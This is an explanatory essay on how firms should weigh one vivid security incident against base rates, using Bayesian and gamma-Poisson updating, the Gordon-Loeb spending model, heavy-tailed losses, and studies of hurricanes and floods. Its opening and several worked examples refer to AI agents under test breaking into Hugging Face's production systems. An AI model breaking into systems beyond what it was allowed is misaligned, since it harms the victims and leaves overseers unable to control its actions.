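# How organizations change security priorities after a single striking AI incident, and how far base rates should hold them back

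## What the question is and the terms it needs

A security priority is the rank that a threat, or a control against it, receives in an organization's budget or staff time, or in a government's regulation. Priorities often change after a single event, although one event may reveal little about how often such events happen. One company suffers a striking break-in, and within weeks some of the companies that read about it are buying different products and some legislators are drafting rules. Lately many of these events have been AI incidents, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm (incident databases define the term differently). Some are also AI-enabled attacks, in which a cyberattacker used an AI system for some part of the work.

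Companies with annual revenue of just under $100 million spend about $1 million a year on security, according to a survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, reported in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026). Security spending in the survey rose 5%, compared with 4% a year earlier, so the security chief of a manufacturer that size can expect perhaps $50,000 of new money. The chief then learns that AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an incident described in *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026). OpenAI published its own incident report, which is an example of a lab disclosure, an AI developer's own account of misuse, misbehavior or dangerous capability in its models.

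The manufacturer's board wants to know what the firm is doing about AI agents. Anything the chief spends on them beyond the $50,000 must come from something else, such as backups or the half-finished project to put two-factor authentication on every account. The chief must decide how much to move, to what, and for how long. Many real security chiefs face a similar choice. About seven in ten of those in the IANS survey called AI their top priority for new spending, but Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, reports from the same research that overall funding stayed flat.

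### How often, and among whom

A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined group over a defined period, before any news about a particular case. For the chief, it might be that about 9 firms in 100 suffer a significant security incident each year. That figure comes from the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which modeled publicly known incidents from 2008 to 2024 and estimated a yearly probability of 9.3% for a typical firm, up from 2.5% at the start of that period. The estimate is deliberately high. Nobody knows how many organizations exist in the world, so the study divided by the number in its own incident database, which leaves out organizations with no publicly known incident. The true rate for a firm picked at random is lower, possibly much lower.

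DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the British government's annual poll, is an equally respectable source but gives a different figure. It found that 43% of British businesses reported a breach or attack in the past twelve months. The two figures do not conflict, because the British poll includes phishing attacks, and about half of the affected businesses had experienced nothing else. The median cost of the most disruptive case was £0, and only 1% of businesses reported ransomware. A base rate for "attacks" is therefore meaningful only once someone has defined what counts as an attack.

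A base rate depends on the reference class, which is the group of past cases used to calculate it, and every firm belongs to many such groups. The Cyentia Institute estimates that utilities have 0.62 times the median sector's probability of an incident, while firms with revenue between $10 billion and $100 billion have 2.49 times the median organization's. An electricity company with revenue of $20 billion therefore has a below-median risk when classified by sector and an above-median risk when classified by size. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek explains that the probability of an event can change with the way one classifies it. He argues that this problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, though philosophers had mostly treated it as a defect of the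 view that probabilities are frequencies.

Narrowing the class until it fits the firm perfectly doesn't work, because a class of very large, recently merged, coastal electricity companies has too few members to yield a stable rate. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a later reply, argues that people who make many predictions at once can use statistical tools to keep the problem small, but that these tools cannot settle the right class for one individual. That limit is tolerable for an insurer with ten thousand policies, but the security chief of one manufacturer still has to choose a class and defend the choice.

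Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as users, systems or firm-years (one firm observed for one year). Dividing a count of incidents by exposure gives a rate. Forty break-ins in a year are a rate of 10% among 400 firms but 0.01% among 400,000. Accounting for exposure can reverse a ranking. In the Cyentia data, businesses with revenue below $100 million account for the largest share of incidents, but when the analysts compared incidents with the number of firms in each revenue tier, the multiple was 0.53 for firms below $10 million and 620 for corporations above $100 billion.

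### What the news adds

Salience is how strongly an event draws attention, regardless of how common such events are. An AI agent that escapes from its test is more salient than a stolen password, although compromised credentials have been the most common way into company systems for a decade. The Cyentia Institute compared 2024 incidents in its main dataset with 2024 incidents drawn from media coverage, which gives a rough measure of how salience skews the cases readers see. The median loss was $28.5 million in the media sample, about thirty times the $950,000 median in the main dataset. A security chief who learns about cyber risk from the news is therefore learning about much costlier incidents than the typical recorded one.

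The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, as when a board ranks rogue AI agents first because every director can recall the same story. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), who named it, argue in *Availability* that ease of recall is a fair clue to frequency, because frequent events are generally easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency has made a case memorable. In *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973), they give the example of a house fire, which affects a person's estimate of the danger more when they see the house burn than when they read about it in the local paper. Sheridan (2019), in *Cognitive Bias Can Hamper Security Decisions*, describes executives who read about a major breach and plan against it, then discover that the victim was in a different industry, was a different size, and lost a different kind of data.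 Sheridan presents this as a familiar situation but does not count how often it happens.

How much should the news have counted? The answer depends on its likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. An alarm that sounds on 90% of days with an intruder and on 9% of days without one has a likelihood ratio of 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out the rule for using such a ratio. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

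odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

This example applies the rule to invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 firms, and break-ins by AI agents occur independently across them. If such break-ins are rare, each firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of one in a year; if they are common, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Before the news, the chief gives "common" a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The news is that at least one of the firms has had such a break-in.

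If break-ins are common, that news was almost certain. If they are rare, it was still 63% likely, because there were ten thousand chances of 1 in 10,000 each (1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63). The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.63, or about 1.6. The odds that break-ins are common rise from 1:9 to 1.6:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 15%. Averaged over both hypotheses, the firm's own chance of a break-in this year rises from 1.9 in 10,000 to about 2.3 in 10,000.

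Now suppose that the victim was one of only 100 firms closely resembling the chief's own, and that the chief had defined that group before reading the news. The likelihood ratio would be nearly 10, and the probability of "common" would pass 50%, because the same break-in would have occurred with one-hundredth of the exposure.

### Overreaction and three kinds of error

Overreaction means changing a belief or a budget more than the evidence warrants under Bayes' rule and the organization's own stakes; underreaction means changing it less. In the example with 10,000 firms, a chief who raises their estimate from 1.9 to 2.3 in 10,000 has reacted correctly, and one who raises it to 1 in 100 has overreacted badly. A budget change after a headline does not by itself show overreaction, because the evidence and the stakes might have justified it.

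Compared with the benchmark, people sometimes give new evidence too much weight and sometimes too little. Tversky and Kahneman report that subjects who knew a group was 70% engineers and 30% lawyers ignored those proportions once they had read a personality sketch of one member, even when it had no bearing on the person's profession. They also report the opposite error, which psychologists call conservatism. Suppose an urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of one color and one-third of the other, and either color is equally likely to be the majority. Each red ball drawn doubles the odds that red is the majority and each white ball halves them, so a sample of 12 red and 8 white makes the odds 16 to 1. People asked for the odds in problems like this usually give figures far less extreme than the correct ones.

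A security chief can also hold the right belief and still decide badly. "Overreaction" usually brings to mind spending the wrong amount, whether too much or too little, on security or on a threat as a whole. Average budget growth of 5% does not look like panic, though some firms may have changed their budgets much more sharply.

A company can direct its security spending at the wrong target without changing its total security budget. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that large firms now plan to spend much more on tools that monitor their staff's use of AI and on AI models that look for security flaws. Whether those are good targets depends on the intrusions they would stop, and headlines are a poor guide to that. Among nine ways of getting into a company's systems, compromise of the software or hardware supply chain ranked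 third in the media-sourced incidents of 2024 but last in the Cyentia Institute's main dataset. Flaws in public-facing applications ranked sixth in the media-sourced incidents and second in the main dataset. The analysts suspect that reporters dig for supply-chain details because the subject is fashionable, but say that slow official disclosure may explain part of the gap.

Keeping a security priority for the wrong length of time is an error of memory. Tversky and Kahneman remark that seeing an overturned car by the roadside temporarily raises a person's estimate of how likely accidents are. A firm that buys monitoring in August and lets the license lapse in spring has made this error, unless the threat has faded as well. So has a firm that still pays, ten years later, for protection against an attack nobody attempts any more. A company can make this error and also spend too much, on the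 wrong thing.

### Why a priority is more than a probability

Even with a perfect estimate of frequency, the chief could not decide what to fund without also knowing the size of the loss and what a control would achieve. In the simplest accounting, a control's net annual value is the probability of the event in a given year, times the loss it would cause, times the share of that expected loss the control removes, minus the control's annual price.

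Suppose account theft has a 10% chance of happening this year and would cost the manufacturer $600,000. The expected loss is $60,000, and a login control that halves the chance cuts the expected loss by $30,000. Suppose also that a break-in by an AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year and would cost $100 million. The expected loss is $100,000, but if the best monitor on the market stops only one such break-in in ten, it cuts the expected loss by just $10,000. If each product costs $20,000, only the login control pays for itself, even though the expected loss from an agent break-in is larger.

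Expected values also have limits. In the Cyentia Institute's data for the decade to 2024, the median loss was $603,000, but a few enormous losses pulled the mean up to $14 million. The worst 5% of losses exceeded the victim's annual revenue. A firm that could not survive such a loss may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. This is also the best defense of an executive who moves money after one frightening case. The executive may have learned a great deal about how bad such incidents can get, or about which defenses fail, even if the case revealed very little about how often they happen.

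### Three answers

Organizations may overreact to a single striking incident. Reporters pick out the rare and costly cases, and executives who judge by what they can recall will mistake those cases for typical ones. They then move money away from duller controls that would have prevented more harm.

Another possibility is that organizations update about as much as they should. AI systems change so quickly that an old base rate can describe conditions that no longer hold, and one well-documented incident can show that an attack once thought impractical now works. Directing new money toward AI while total spending barely grows is roughly how a careful Bayesian would respond to such evidence.

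Organizations may also do too little, or do something and soon forget it. Interviewees told DSIT's researchers that high-profile attacks had made cyber risk a higher priority in their organizations, but the share of businesses running staff training or awareness sessions was 19%, the same as a year earlier. If practice changes that little when concern rises, the greater danger is that organizations will fail, even after a striking incident, to fix weaknesses that base rates already gave them reason to fix.

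## How far one incident should move an estimate

Statisticians have a standard way to work out how far one incident should move an estimate of how often such incidents happen. They assume that incidents follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently and at a constant average rate. They describe their uncertainty about that rate with a gamma distribution, a curve over the possible rates set by two numbers. The shape, a, works like a count of past incidents, and the exposure, b, works like the number of firm-years over which they were observed. The average rate under the curve is a/b.

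Updating the curve takes only addition: new events are added to a and new firm-years to b. After one event in t further firm-years, the estimate becomes

mean rate = (a + 1) / (b + t)

*The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) sets out the same procedure for the losses firms suffer when their processes, people or systems fail. Expert opinion can supply the starting values of a and b, and the firm's own loss records then gradually outweigh it.

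Suppose a security chief is estimating the yearly rates of two hazards, using invented numbers. The first hazard is familiar, with 20 known account thefts in 100 firm-years, a rate of 0.20 a year. One more theft in the next firm-year moves the estimate to 21/101, or about 0.208. The second hazard is new, perhaps a break-in by an AI agent, and the chief starts with a = 0.5 events and b = 50 firm-years, a rate of 0.01. The 0.5 represents a weak opinion that the chief would readily give up, not an observed count. One break-in in the next firm-year moves this estimate to 1.5/51, or about 0.029.

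The same evidence raises one estimate by 4% and nearly triples the other, though even then the new hazard remains about seven times rarer than the familiar one. When b is much larger than t, one event multiplies the estimate by roughly 1 + 1/a, so the size of the jump depends on a, the number of events the earlier opinion was worth. A second chief who also put the new hazard at 0.01, but with more confidence (a = 5, b = 500), would move only to 0.012. Both chiefs have followed the rule. They can check each other's reactions only if they write down a and b before the news arrives, because afterwards some choice of the two can justify almost any reaction.

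### When the rate may have changed

A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for AI-enabled attacks, since a decade of quiet years is weak evidence about future attacks if attackers have just acquired a new tool. The simplest way to allow for this is to consider two possible rates. Suppose the chief gives a 90% probability to the old rate of 0.05 events a year and 10% to a new rate of 0.5, and the firm then has one event in a year.

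In a Poisson process with rate r, the probability of exactly one event in a year is r × e^(−r). That comes to 0.303 in the new regime and 0.048 in the old one, so the likelihood ratio is about 6.4. The odds of the new regime rise from 1:9 to 6.4:9, so its probability rises from 10% to about 41%. The expected rate rises from 0.095 to 0.24 events a year.

Each year without an event then multiplies the odds of the new regime by e^(−0.45), or about 0.64, so after roughly four such years the probability is back near 10%. With these numbers, a chief who returned to the old budget after one quiet year would have done so too soon.

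Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, applied several such models to the 2011 Fukushima accident. They counted nine earlier core meltdowns in the world's reactors, including partial ones, and treated the three at Fukushima as a single tenth event. If the rate per reactor-year is constant, the tenth event raises the count by 11% and the year's operation of some 433 reactors raises the total reactor-years by about 3%, so the estimated rate rises by only 8%. A gamma-Poisson update that started from earlier engineering studies gave almost the same increase.

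They then let the rate decline over time, as reactors became safer. Because this model had predicted far fewer meltdowns by 2011, the disaster more than tripled its estimate. In their last model, observations also lose about 19% of their weight each year. By 2011 the previous meltdown, in 1989, had kept roughly 1% of its weight, and the disaster raised the estimated rate from 0.000044 to 0.00195 per reactor-year. That is a 44-fold increase, although the paper's abstract gives it as tenfold.

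One disaster therefore justified an increase of 8% or of several thousand percent, depending on how relevant the record of 1960s reactors was to those of 2011. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the model in which older evidence counts for less, because a statistical test rejected the assumption that the years were independent. But ten meltdowns are little evidence for choosing a model. In *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), they compared three definitions of an accident and found that the independence assumption failed once they included less serious ones. The choice of reference class therefore affects both the base rate and the choice of model.

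Confirming a change of regime can take decades. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear incidents and accidents, found one around the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Separate curves for the years before and after it fitted the record better than a single curve, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. That comparison used data up to 2014, whereas a regulator in May 1986 had almost no data from after the disaster and had to act on a probability much closer to the 41% in the illustration.

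Some increases in risk last only weeks, as when criminals rush to exploit a newly discovered flaw before firms repair it. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, simulated an organization that normally faces attacks at a rate of 27 a year. Each attack adds 9 to that yearly rate, and half of that increase fades after about 17 days. An organization that adjusted its spending as attacks arrived did up to 15% better than one with the best constant budget, but the gain was under 3% for an organization that was already well protected. The researchers chose these attack rates themselves because they lacked reliable figures for single organizations. They note that if the rate is constant and known, an attack provides no new information about risk, and the best spending plan ignores it.

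### Someone, somewhere

The events so far have come from a group whose exposure the chief was already tracking, but most news is about firms the chief was not tracking. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and each has either a 1% or a 2% chance of a given kind of break-in this year, independently of the others. At 1%, the probability that at least one firm is hit is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. At 2%, it is even closer to 100%. News that some firm was hit therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.00004 in favor of the higher rate, and a chief who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 50.001%. If the break-in had happened at the chief's own firm, the ratio would have been 2 and the probability 67%.

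The earlier example with 10,000 firms gave a larger ratio, 1.6, because break-ins there might have been so rare that a year could easily pass without one. When a hazard is common enough to hit somebody every year, a single report of it provides almost no evidence about how often it happens.

A full count can help distinguish a 1% break-in rate from a 2% rate. If exactly 10 of the 1,000 firms had a break-in, the evidence favors the 1% rate by about 23 to 1. If 20 did, it favors the 2% rate by about 50 to 1. But a reporter who picks the most dramatic case may write much the same article whether there were 10 break-ins or 20. In the Cyentia Institute's data, the public record grew by about 3,000 significant incidents a quarter in 2024, or 33 a day. In 2008 it grew by about 450 a quarter, which still gave an editor five a day to choose from.

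When exposure is counted properly, news of an incident can even lower the estimate. The chief who put the new hazard at 0.01 a year, with a = 0.5 and b = 50, should expect about ten break-ins a year among 1,000 similar firms. If the chief learns of one that year and can be sure that the other 999 firms had none, the estimate should fall to 1.5/1,050, or about 0.0014.

The chief can rarely be sure that victims make every break-in public. If they make public only one in ten, a year of watching 1,000 firms counts as 100 firm-years of exposure, and the estimate becomes 1.5/150, the same 0.01 as before. How far the news should change the estimate, and in which direction, depends on how many similar cases stay hidden.

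### Possible, or undefended

An incident may also prove that something can happen. After AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's production systems, nobody could reasonably hold that such a break-in was impossible. Suppose a security chief had thought there was a 50% probability that such an attack was possible and, if it was, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. One verified case doubles the chief's overall estimate, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. A more skeptical colleague, who had given only a 1% probability to the attack being possible, must raise the estimate a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to the same 1 in 1,000. Only the first verified case can have this effect, because a second is evidence only about frequency and the usual arithmetic applies.

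News that a control fails changes the estimated probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a login product lets through 5% of break-in attempts, and a published incident reveals a trick that raises this to 60%. A firm that uses the product should now expect twelve times as many successful break-ins, even if attackers try no more often than before. A firm with a different product may have nothing to change. Such news is also unusually easy to act on, because a firm with a reliable technical account of the incident can try the trick on its own systems and learn within days whether it works.

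Fukushima provided evidence both that a catastrophe was possible and that a safeguard had failed. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque cite the comment that a nuclear catastrophe can strike even a technologically advanced democracy. They also point out that the plant's operator and the Japanese regulator had ignored past waves higher than 10 meters in the area, which experts had known about since the 1980s. They think other plants probably stand in similarly hazardous places under similarly weak supervision. For the owner of such a plant, learning about this failure was more useful than knowing any worldwide rate of meltdowns.

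### From probability to money

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a model of how much to spend that many later papers have extended. It starts with three quantities: the probability t that someone attacks, the vulnerability v (the probability that an attack succeeds), and the loss λ if it does. The expected loss without new spending is t × v × λ. If the firm spends an amount z, the vulnerability falls from v to some lower value S(z, v), and the net benefit is

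[v − S(z, v)] × t × λ − z

If each additional dollar helps less than the one before, the firm should stop spending when the last dollar reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of the function S, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. In one family, S equals v × e^(−kz), where k measures how quickly spending reduces S. If the first dollar removes x dollars of expected loss, the best spending is ln(x)/x of the expected loss when x is above 1, and nothing otherwise. When x is 100, protection is so effective that spending about 5% of the expected loss is enough. The share peaks at x = e, where it equals 1/e.

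Their other family includes a simple case in which the first $100,000 of spending halves the vulnerability. The table applies this case to the two hazards above, before and after one event at the firm, using invented losses of $1 million per account theft and $5 million per agent break-in.

| | Account theft | Agent break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 0.20 → 0.208 | 0.01 → 0.029 |
| Expected yearly loss | $200,000 → $208,000 | $50,000 → $147,000 |
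| Best yearly spending | $41,400 → $44,200 | $0 → $21,300 |

One account theft justifies about $2,800 of extra spending. One agent break-in justifies $21,300, up from nothing, because the expected loss is now high enough for the first dollar of spending to pay for itself. This is a large reaction to a single event, but it is correct in this example. It would use less than half of the manufacturer's $50,000 of new money, and account theft would still justify about twice as much total spending as agent break-ins.

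The 37% bound has become a rule of thumb. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to safeguards for AI agents, such as human review and automatic circuit breakers, and argues that a program is over-insuring if it spends more than about a third of the expected harm. This claim goes beyond what Gordon and Loeb proved. Their model covers a single period and a single threat, and it assumes that the firm considers only average outcomes and that new security has no fixed costs. A firm building its first system for recording what its agents do will have fixed costs, which Gordon and Loeb say can push the optimal total spending above the bound.

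Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% is a limit for every reasonable function S. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that it is not by finding functions that meet all their conditions but call for spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Without one technical smoothness requirement, the figure can come arbitrarily close to 100%. In response, *Investing in Cybersecurity* states that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov have extended the 37% result to a large range of functions, but it accepts that the result can fail outside their assumptions. Only empirical evidence can show which function describes a real control.

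The assumption of a fixed probability of attack matters more in practice, because real attackers choose their targets and may choose differently once a target has improved its defenses. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and gains. It finds that the original model's recommended spending is generally too low, and that a defender's best choice may sometimes be to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The 37% bound is therefore a useful check on a budget inflated by a headline, but exceeding it is not necessarily a mistake.

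Gordon and Loeb also found that spending the most on whatever an incident has shown to be weakest, a common instinct, can be a mistake. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. At 50%, the best amount is about $47,000. If an incident reveals that the vulnerability is actually 90%, the best amount falls to zero, because securing such a vulnerable system costs more than it saves. The firm would do better to replace the system or keep less valuable data on it.

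### Heavy tails

These calculations all use a single figure for the loss, which is hard to estimate for cyber incidents. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied how many people's personal data each breach exposed. They found that the probability of a breach at least as large as V falls in proportion to 1/V^0.7, so a breach ten times as large is only about five times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size contributes twice as much to the average as the one before, and if size has no upper limit, the average is infinite. Without such a limit, the average is infinite whenever the exponent, called the tail index, is 1 or less. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses.

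No firm can lose an infinite amount, so in practice the average loss depends on how much the firm has to lose. Suppose every incident costs at least $1 million and the tail index is 0.7. Half of all incidents then cost less than $2.7 million. The average is $4.3 million for a firm that can lose at most $10 million, but $24 million for one that can lose $1 billion. If the larger firm faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident each year, its expected loss is $24,000 a year. Using the median loss instead of the average would put the figure at only $2,700. A control that costs $5,000 a year and halves the risk would then look wasteful, even though it reduces the expected loss by $12,000 a year.

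A small probability can therefore justify action. A single extreme case can also change the estimated loss much more than the estimated frequency. Suppose the 20 account thefts in the earlier example cost $1 million each on average, and the next one costs $200 million. The estimated frequency rises by 4%, but the average recorded loss rises more than tenfold. A security chief who had assumed a heavy tail would already have allowed for such a loss and would need to change the estimate much less.

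The frequency of the very largest cyber events remains uncertain. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 cyber events that each hit several organizations. They measured size by the number of victims, as a proxy for financial loss, and estimated that an event ten times as large is five to seven times as rare. They calculated that an event the size of the MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, should happen about every 4 years, and one a hundred times larger about every 206 years. The 206-year figure is very rough, because repeating the calculation on resampled data gave results with a standard deviation of 621 years. Two other curves fitted the data about equally well and imply that giant events are rarer.

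Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model, so their bound doesn't apply in the cases where the tail matters most. Without a bound, almost any purchase can look justified if the imagined disaster is large enough. The security chief still needs some evidence that the control would prevent the disaster, and has to apply the same reasoning to the less striking threats competing for the money. Ransomware losses also have a heavy tail; the Cyentia Institute estimates that one in ten exceeded $27.6 million in 2024.

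## How people and managers weigh vivid events

The calculations so far describe how a careful reasoner would respond to one incident. Psychologists and economists have measured how people respond in practice. The simplest evidence comes from lab experiments, where the experimenter knows the right answer.

Tversky and Kahneman played people recordings of 39 names. Some recordings contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, while in others the men were the famous ones. When asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to recall the names, remembered about 12 of the 19 famous ones and 8 of the 20 others. In another task, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105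 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place.

In both tasks people judged frequency by what came to mind, although fame and how they search their memory have nothing to do with frequency. Unlike someone guessing about a list of names, company managers have records and colleagues to consult, and shareholders lose money when managers guess badly, so one might expect companies to avoid the error.

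### Firms that a hurricane missed

Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, looked for overreaction in the cash reserves of 11,948 American companies. They took 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that each caused more than $5 billion of damage, and compared companies headquartered in counties just outside the disaster area with companies farther away over the same period. The counties just outside were on average 35 miles from the nearest affected one, and the storm had missed them by chance. Companies keep cash partly to protect against sudden shortages, so Dessaint and Matray treated a rise in cash as a sign that managers perceived more risk.

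Over the following year, the near-miss companies raised their cash by an average of 0.84 percentage points of total assets relative to the distant ones. The increase peaked at about 1.1 points, or $15 million per company, around the start of the next hurricane season. It then shrank, and within two years it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the peak, the companies' regulatory filings were also 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk, and this increase disappeared within two years as well.

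Companies also got used to near misses. In a separate calculation that adjusted for company age, the first near miss raised cash by about 2.1 points and the second by about 1.9. Dessaint and Matray detected no response from the third onward.

When a company reacts to a disaster, an economist usually can't tell whether it overreacted, because its managers may have learned something from the disaster. Hurricanes nearly remove this difficulty. About two a year have struck the American mainland since 1850, with no upward or downward trend, and Dessaint and Matray found that hurricanes were no more likely to strike a near-miss county in the following two years. A manager who knew the record therefore had almost no reason to change their estimate of the risk, so any large change counts as overreaction. A company's finances also can't affect where a storm goes, so its cash holdings could not have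 caused the near miss.

Managers who did not know the record might still have been learning from the storm. Dessaint and Matray answer this objection with a calculation. Suppose a manager puts the yearly chance of a hurricane at 6%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, which in the previous section's notation means a = 4 and b ≈ 67. One hurricane should raise the estimate to about 7.5%. Each quiet year should then lower it by less than a tenth of a point. At that rate, the estimate would take about eight years to lose even half of the increase, but the companies gave up all of their extra cash in 21 months.

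They also tested whether the storm had affected the near-miss companies indirectly, for example by bringing them new customers or making them postpone investment, and found no detectable change in sales or investment. Companies that had once suffered badly in a hurricane also raised their cash holdings when a storm struck hundreds of miles away. American companies exposed to earthquakes did the same after violent earthquakes in other countries.

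The size of the mistake is harder to establish. A hurricane cost a company in its path about $14 million in market value. A near-miss company had a 6% chance of being hit, so its expected loss was about $0.8 million. Dessaint and Matray compare that loss with the $15 million of extra cash, but this exaggerates the error, because a company that puts $15 million in reserve still has the money. These companies earned 0.4% a year on their cash when Treasury bills paid 4.1%, so the average extra reserve of $11 million cost them about $400,000 a year in lost interest.

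A better sign of waste is that investors valued each extra dollar of cash at 29 cents less in a near-miss company than in a distant one. The risk was the same before the storm as two years after it, so a reserve that rose and fell in between must have been wrong at some point. The usual reserve may have been too low, and companies briefly corrected it after the storm. But Dessaint and Matray think the higher reserve was the mistake, because even the companies that a hurricane hit lost cash worth only about 0.6% of their assets.

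Large companies reacted less than small ones. Dessaint and Matray attribute this partly to the fact that large companies can get credit more easily and depend less on one local economy, but also to the fact that they tend to make decisions in committees. A vivid event may have less influence when several people have to agree on the response.

### Floods, forgetting and television

Homeowners' demand for flood insurance rises and falls in a similar way after a flood, though perhaps for a different reason. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) tracked purchases of flood insurance across the United States, where the federal government sets the price and does not raise it for homes that have flooded. In communities hit by a large flood, policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9% above their earlier level. The effect then faded and was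 no longer detectable after nine years.

Insurance purchases also rose in dry communities that shared a television market with a flooded one. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities. Local stations in those markets had broadcast more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Viewers responded to news of a flood with little regard for how relevant it was to their own homes. Within a television market, the increase in dry communities did not depend on their distance from the flood, and it was no larger when the flood had struck the county whose flood history most resembled their own.

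Gallagher then asked whether people who follow Bayes' rule could behave this way. A homeowner who uses fifty years of flood records should raise their estimate of flood risk slightly after one more flood and lower it slowly afterwards. Gallagher's simulations of such homeowners could not reproduce both the size of the jump in insurance and the speed of its decline. The simulations fit best when homeowners gave older floods less weight each year.

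A hypothetical example shows how forgetting makes risk estimates spike. Suppose a town has had 5 floods in 50 years. A resident who counts them all puts the yearly chance at 10%. Another flood raises this to 6/51, or about 12%, and after nine quiet years the estimate is back at 10%. A neighbor also starts at 10%, but gives each past year a fifth less weight with every year that passes, which leaves the equivalent of about five years of evidence. The same flood raises the neighbor's estimate to 28%, and after five quiet years it has fallen to 9%. The neighbor updates correctly on the evidence they remember, but their estimate swings more because they remember too little.

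Gallagher could not establish why people give less weight to old floods. They may forget them, or they may wrongly believe that old floods reveal little about present risk. The availability heuristic also fits the data. Or the people who remember a flood may move away. Insurance take-up fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which supports this explanation, but the initial jump was no larger in counties where more newcomers arrived each year. If a company's security staff changes often, the company could likewise come to give past incidents less weight, even if no individual forgets them.

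According to Gallagher, most researchers think Americans buy too little flood insurance. If they are right, people improved their coverage by buying insurance after a flood, and their mistake was letting it lapse. This defense is weaker for the communities that stayed dry, where people bought insurance regardless of whether the flood was relevant to their own risk, and some may have bought more than they needed. Most homeowners also pay premiums 30–40% higher than their expected damage.

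### Investors who reacted too little

Investors can also underreact to a striking event. *Pricing Poseidon* (Kruttli, Roth Tran and Watugala, 2024) examines stock options, whose prices reflect how much investors expect a share price to swing. When a hurricane struck, the expected swings rose by up to 18% for companies with all their premises within 50 miles of the storm's eye. The actual swings were larger still, and investors kept underestimating them for about 30 trading days.

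This underreaction largely ended after Hurricane Sandy, which struck the New York area in 2012 and closed the New York Stock Exchange for two days. Many fund managers live and work in the area, which had escaped most direct hits until then. Hurricane Katrina, the most damaging storm before Sandy, struck Louisiana in 2005, but the market's estimates did not improve in the same way afterward. Kruttli and colleagues suggest that investors paid more attention after experiencing a hurricane themselves.

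If Kruttli and colleagues are right, a vivid event made these investors more accurate. The evidence is less conclusive than a comparison across many storms would be, because other market changes around 2012 could have had the same effect. They ruled out one alternative explanation, rising public concern about climate change. After later hurricanes, they generally found no detectable error in investors' estimates, except that options on the affected companies were somewhat too expensive around 20 to 30 trading days after landfall.

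Professional investors can overreact too. Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* that fund managers inside a major disaster region avoided the shares of companies there much more than distant managers did. The researchers, who had expected professionals to be immune, attribute this to salience rather than better local knowledge, because the aversion faded with time and with distance from the disaster. It could cost the funds' investors money after hurricanes and tornadoes. Russell Wermers, one of the researchers, explains in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *How Climate Disasters Impact Investment Decisions* that managers sold at fire-sale prices and the shares then recovered.

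These results are compatible with those from the options market, because a local manager can be too pessimistic about what a damaged company is worth while investors as a whole underestimate how much its share price will move.

A disaster can also affect decisions about companies it did not hit. Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, examined 357,649 votes by institutional investors on environmental proposals at American companies. Mutual funds based in an area that a hurricane had just struck were significantly more likely to support such proposals at companies outside that area. The votes alone cannot show whether the storm distorted fund managers' judgment or drew their attention to a risk they had neglected.

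### Weak news and strong news

The managers in the hurricane study overreacted to weak evidence. They had to judge whether another hurricane was likely, and they had learned almost nothing about that from the nearby storm. The options investors had much stronger evidence, because they were judging how much a hurricane would disrupt a company it had actually hit, but they underreacted to it.

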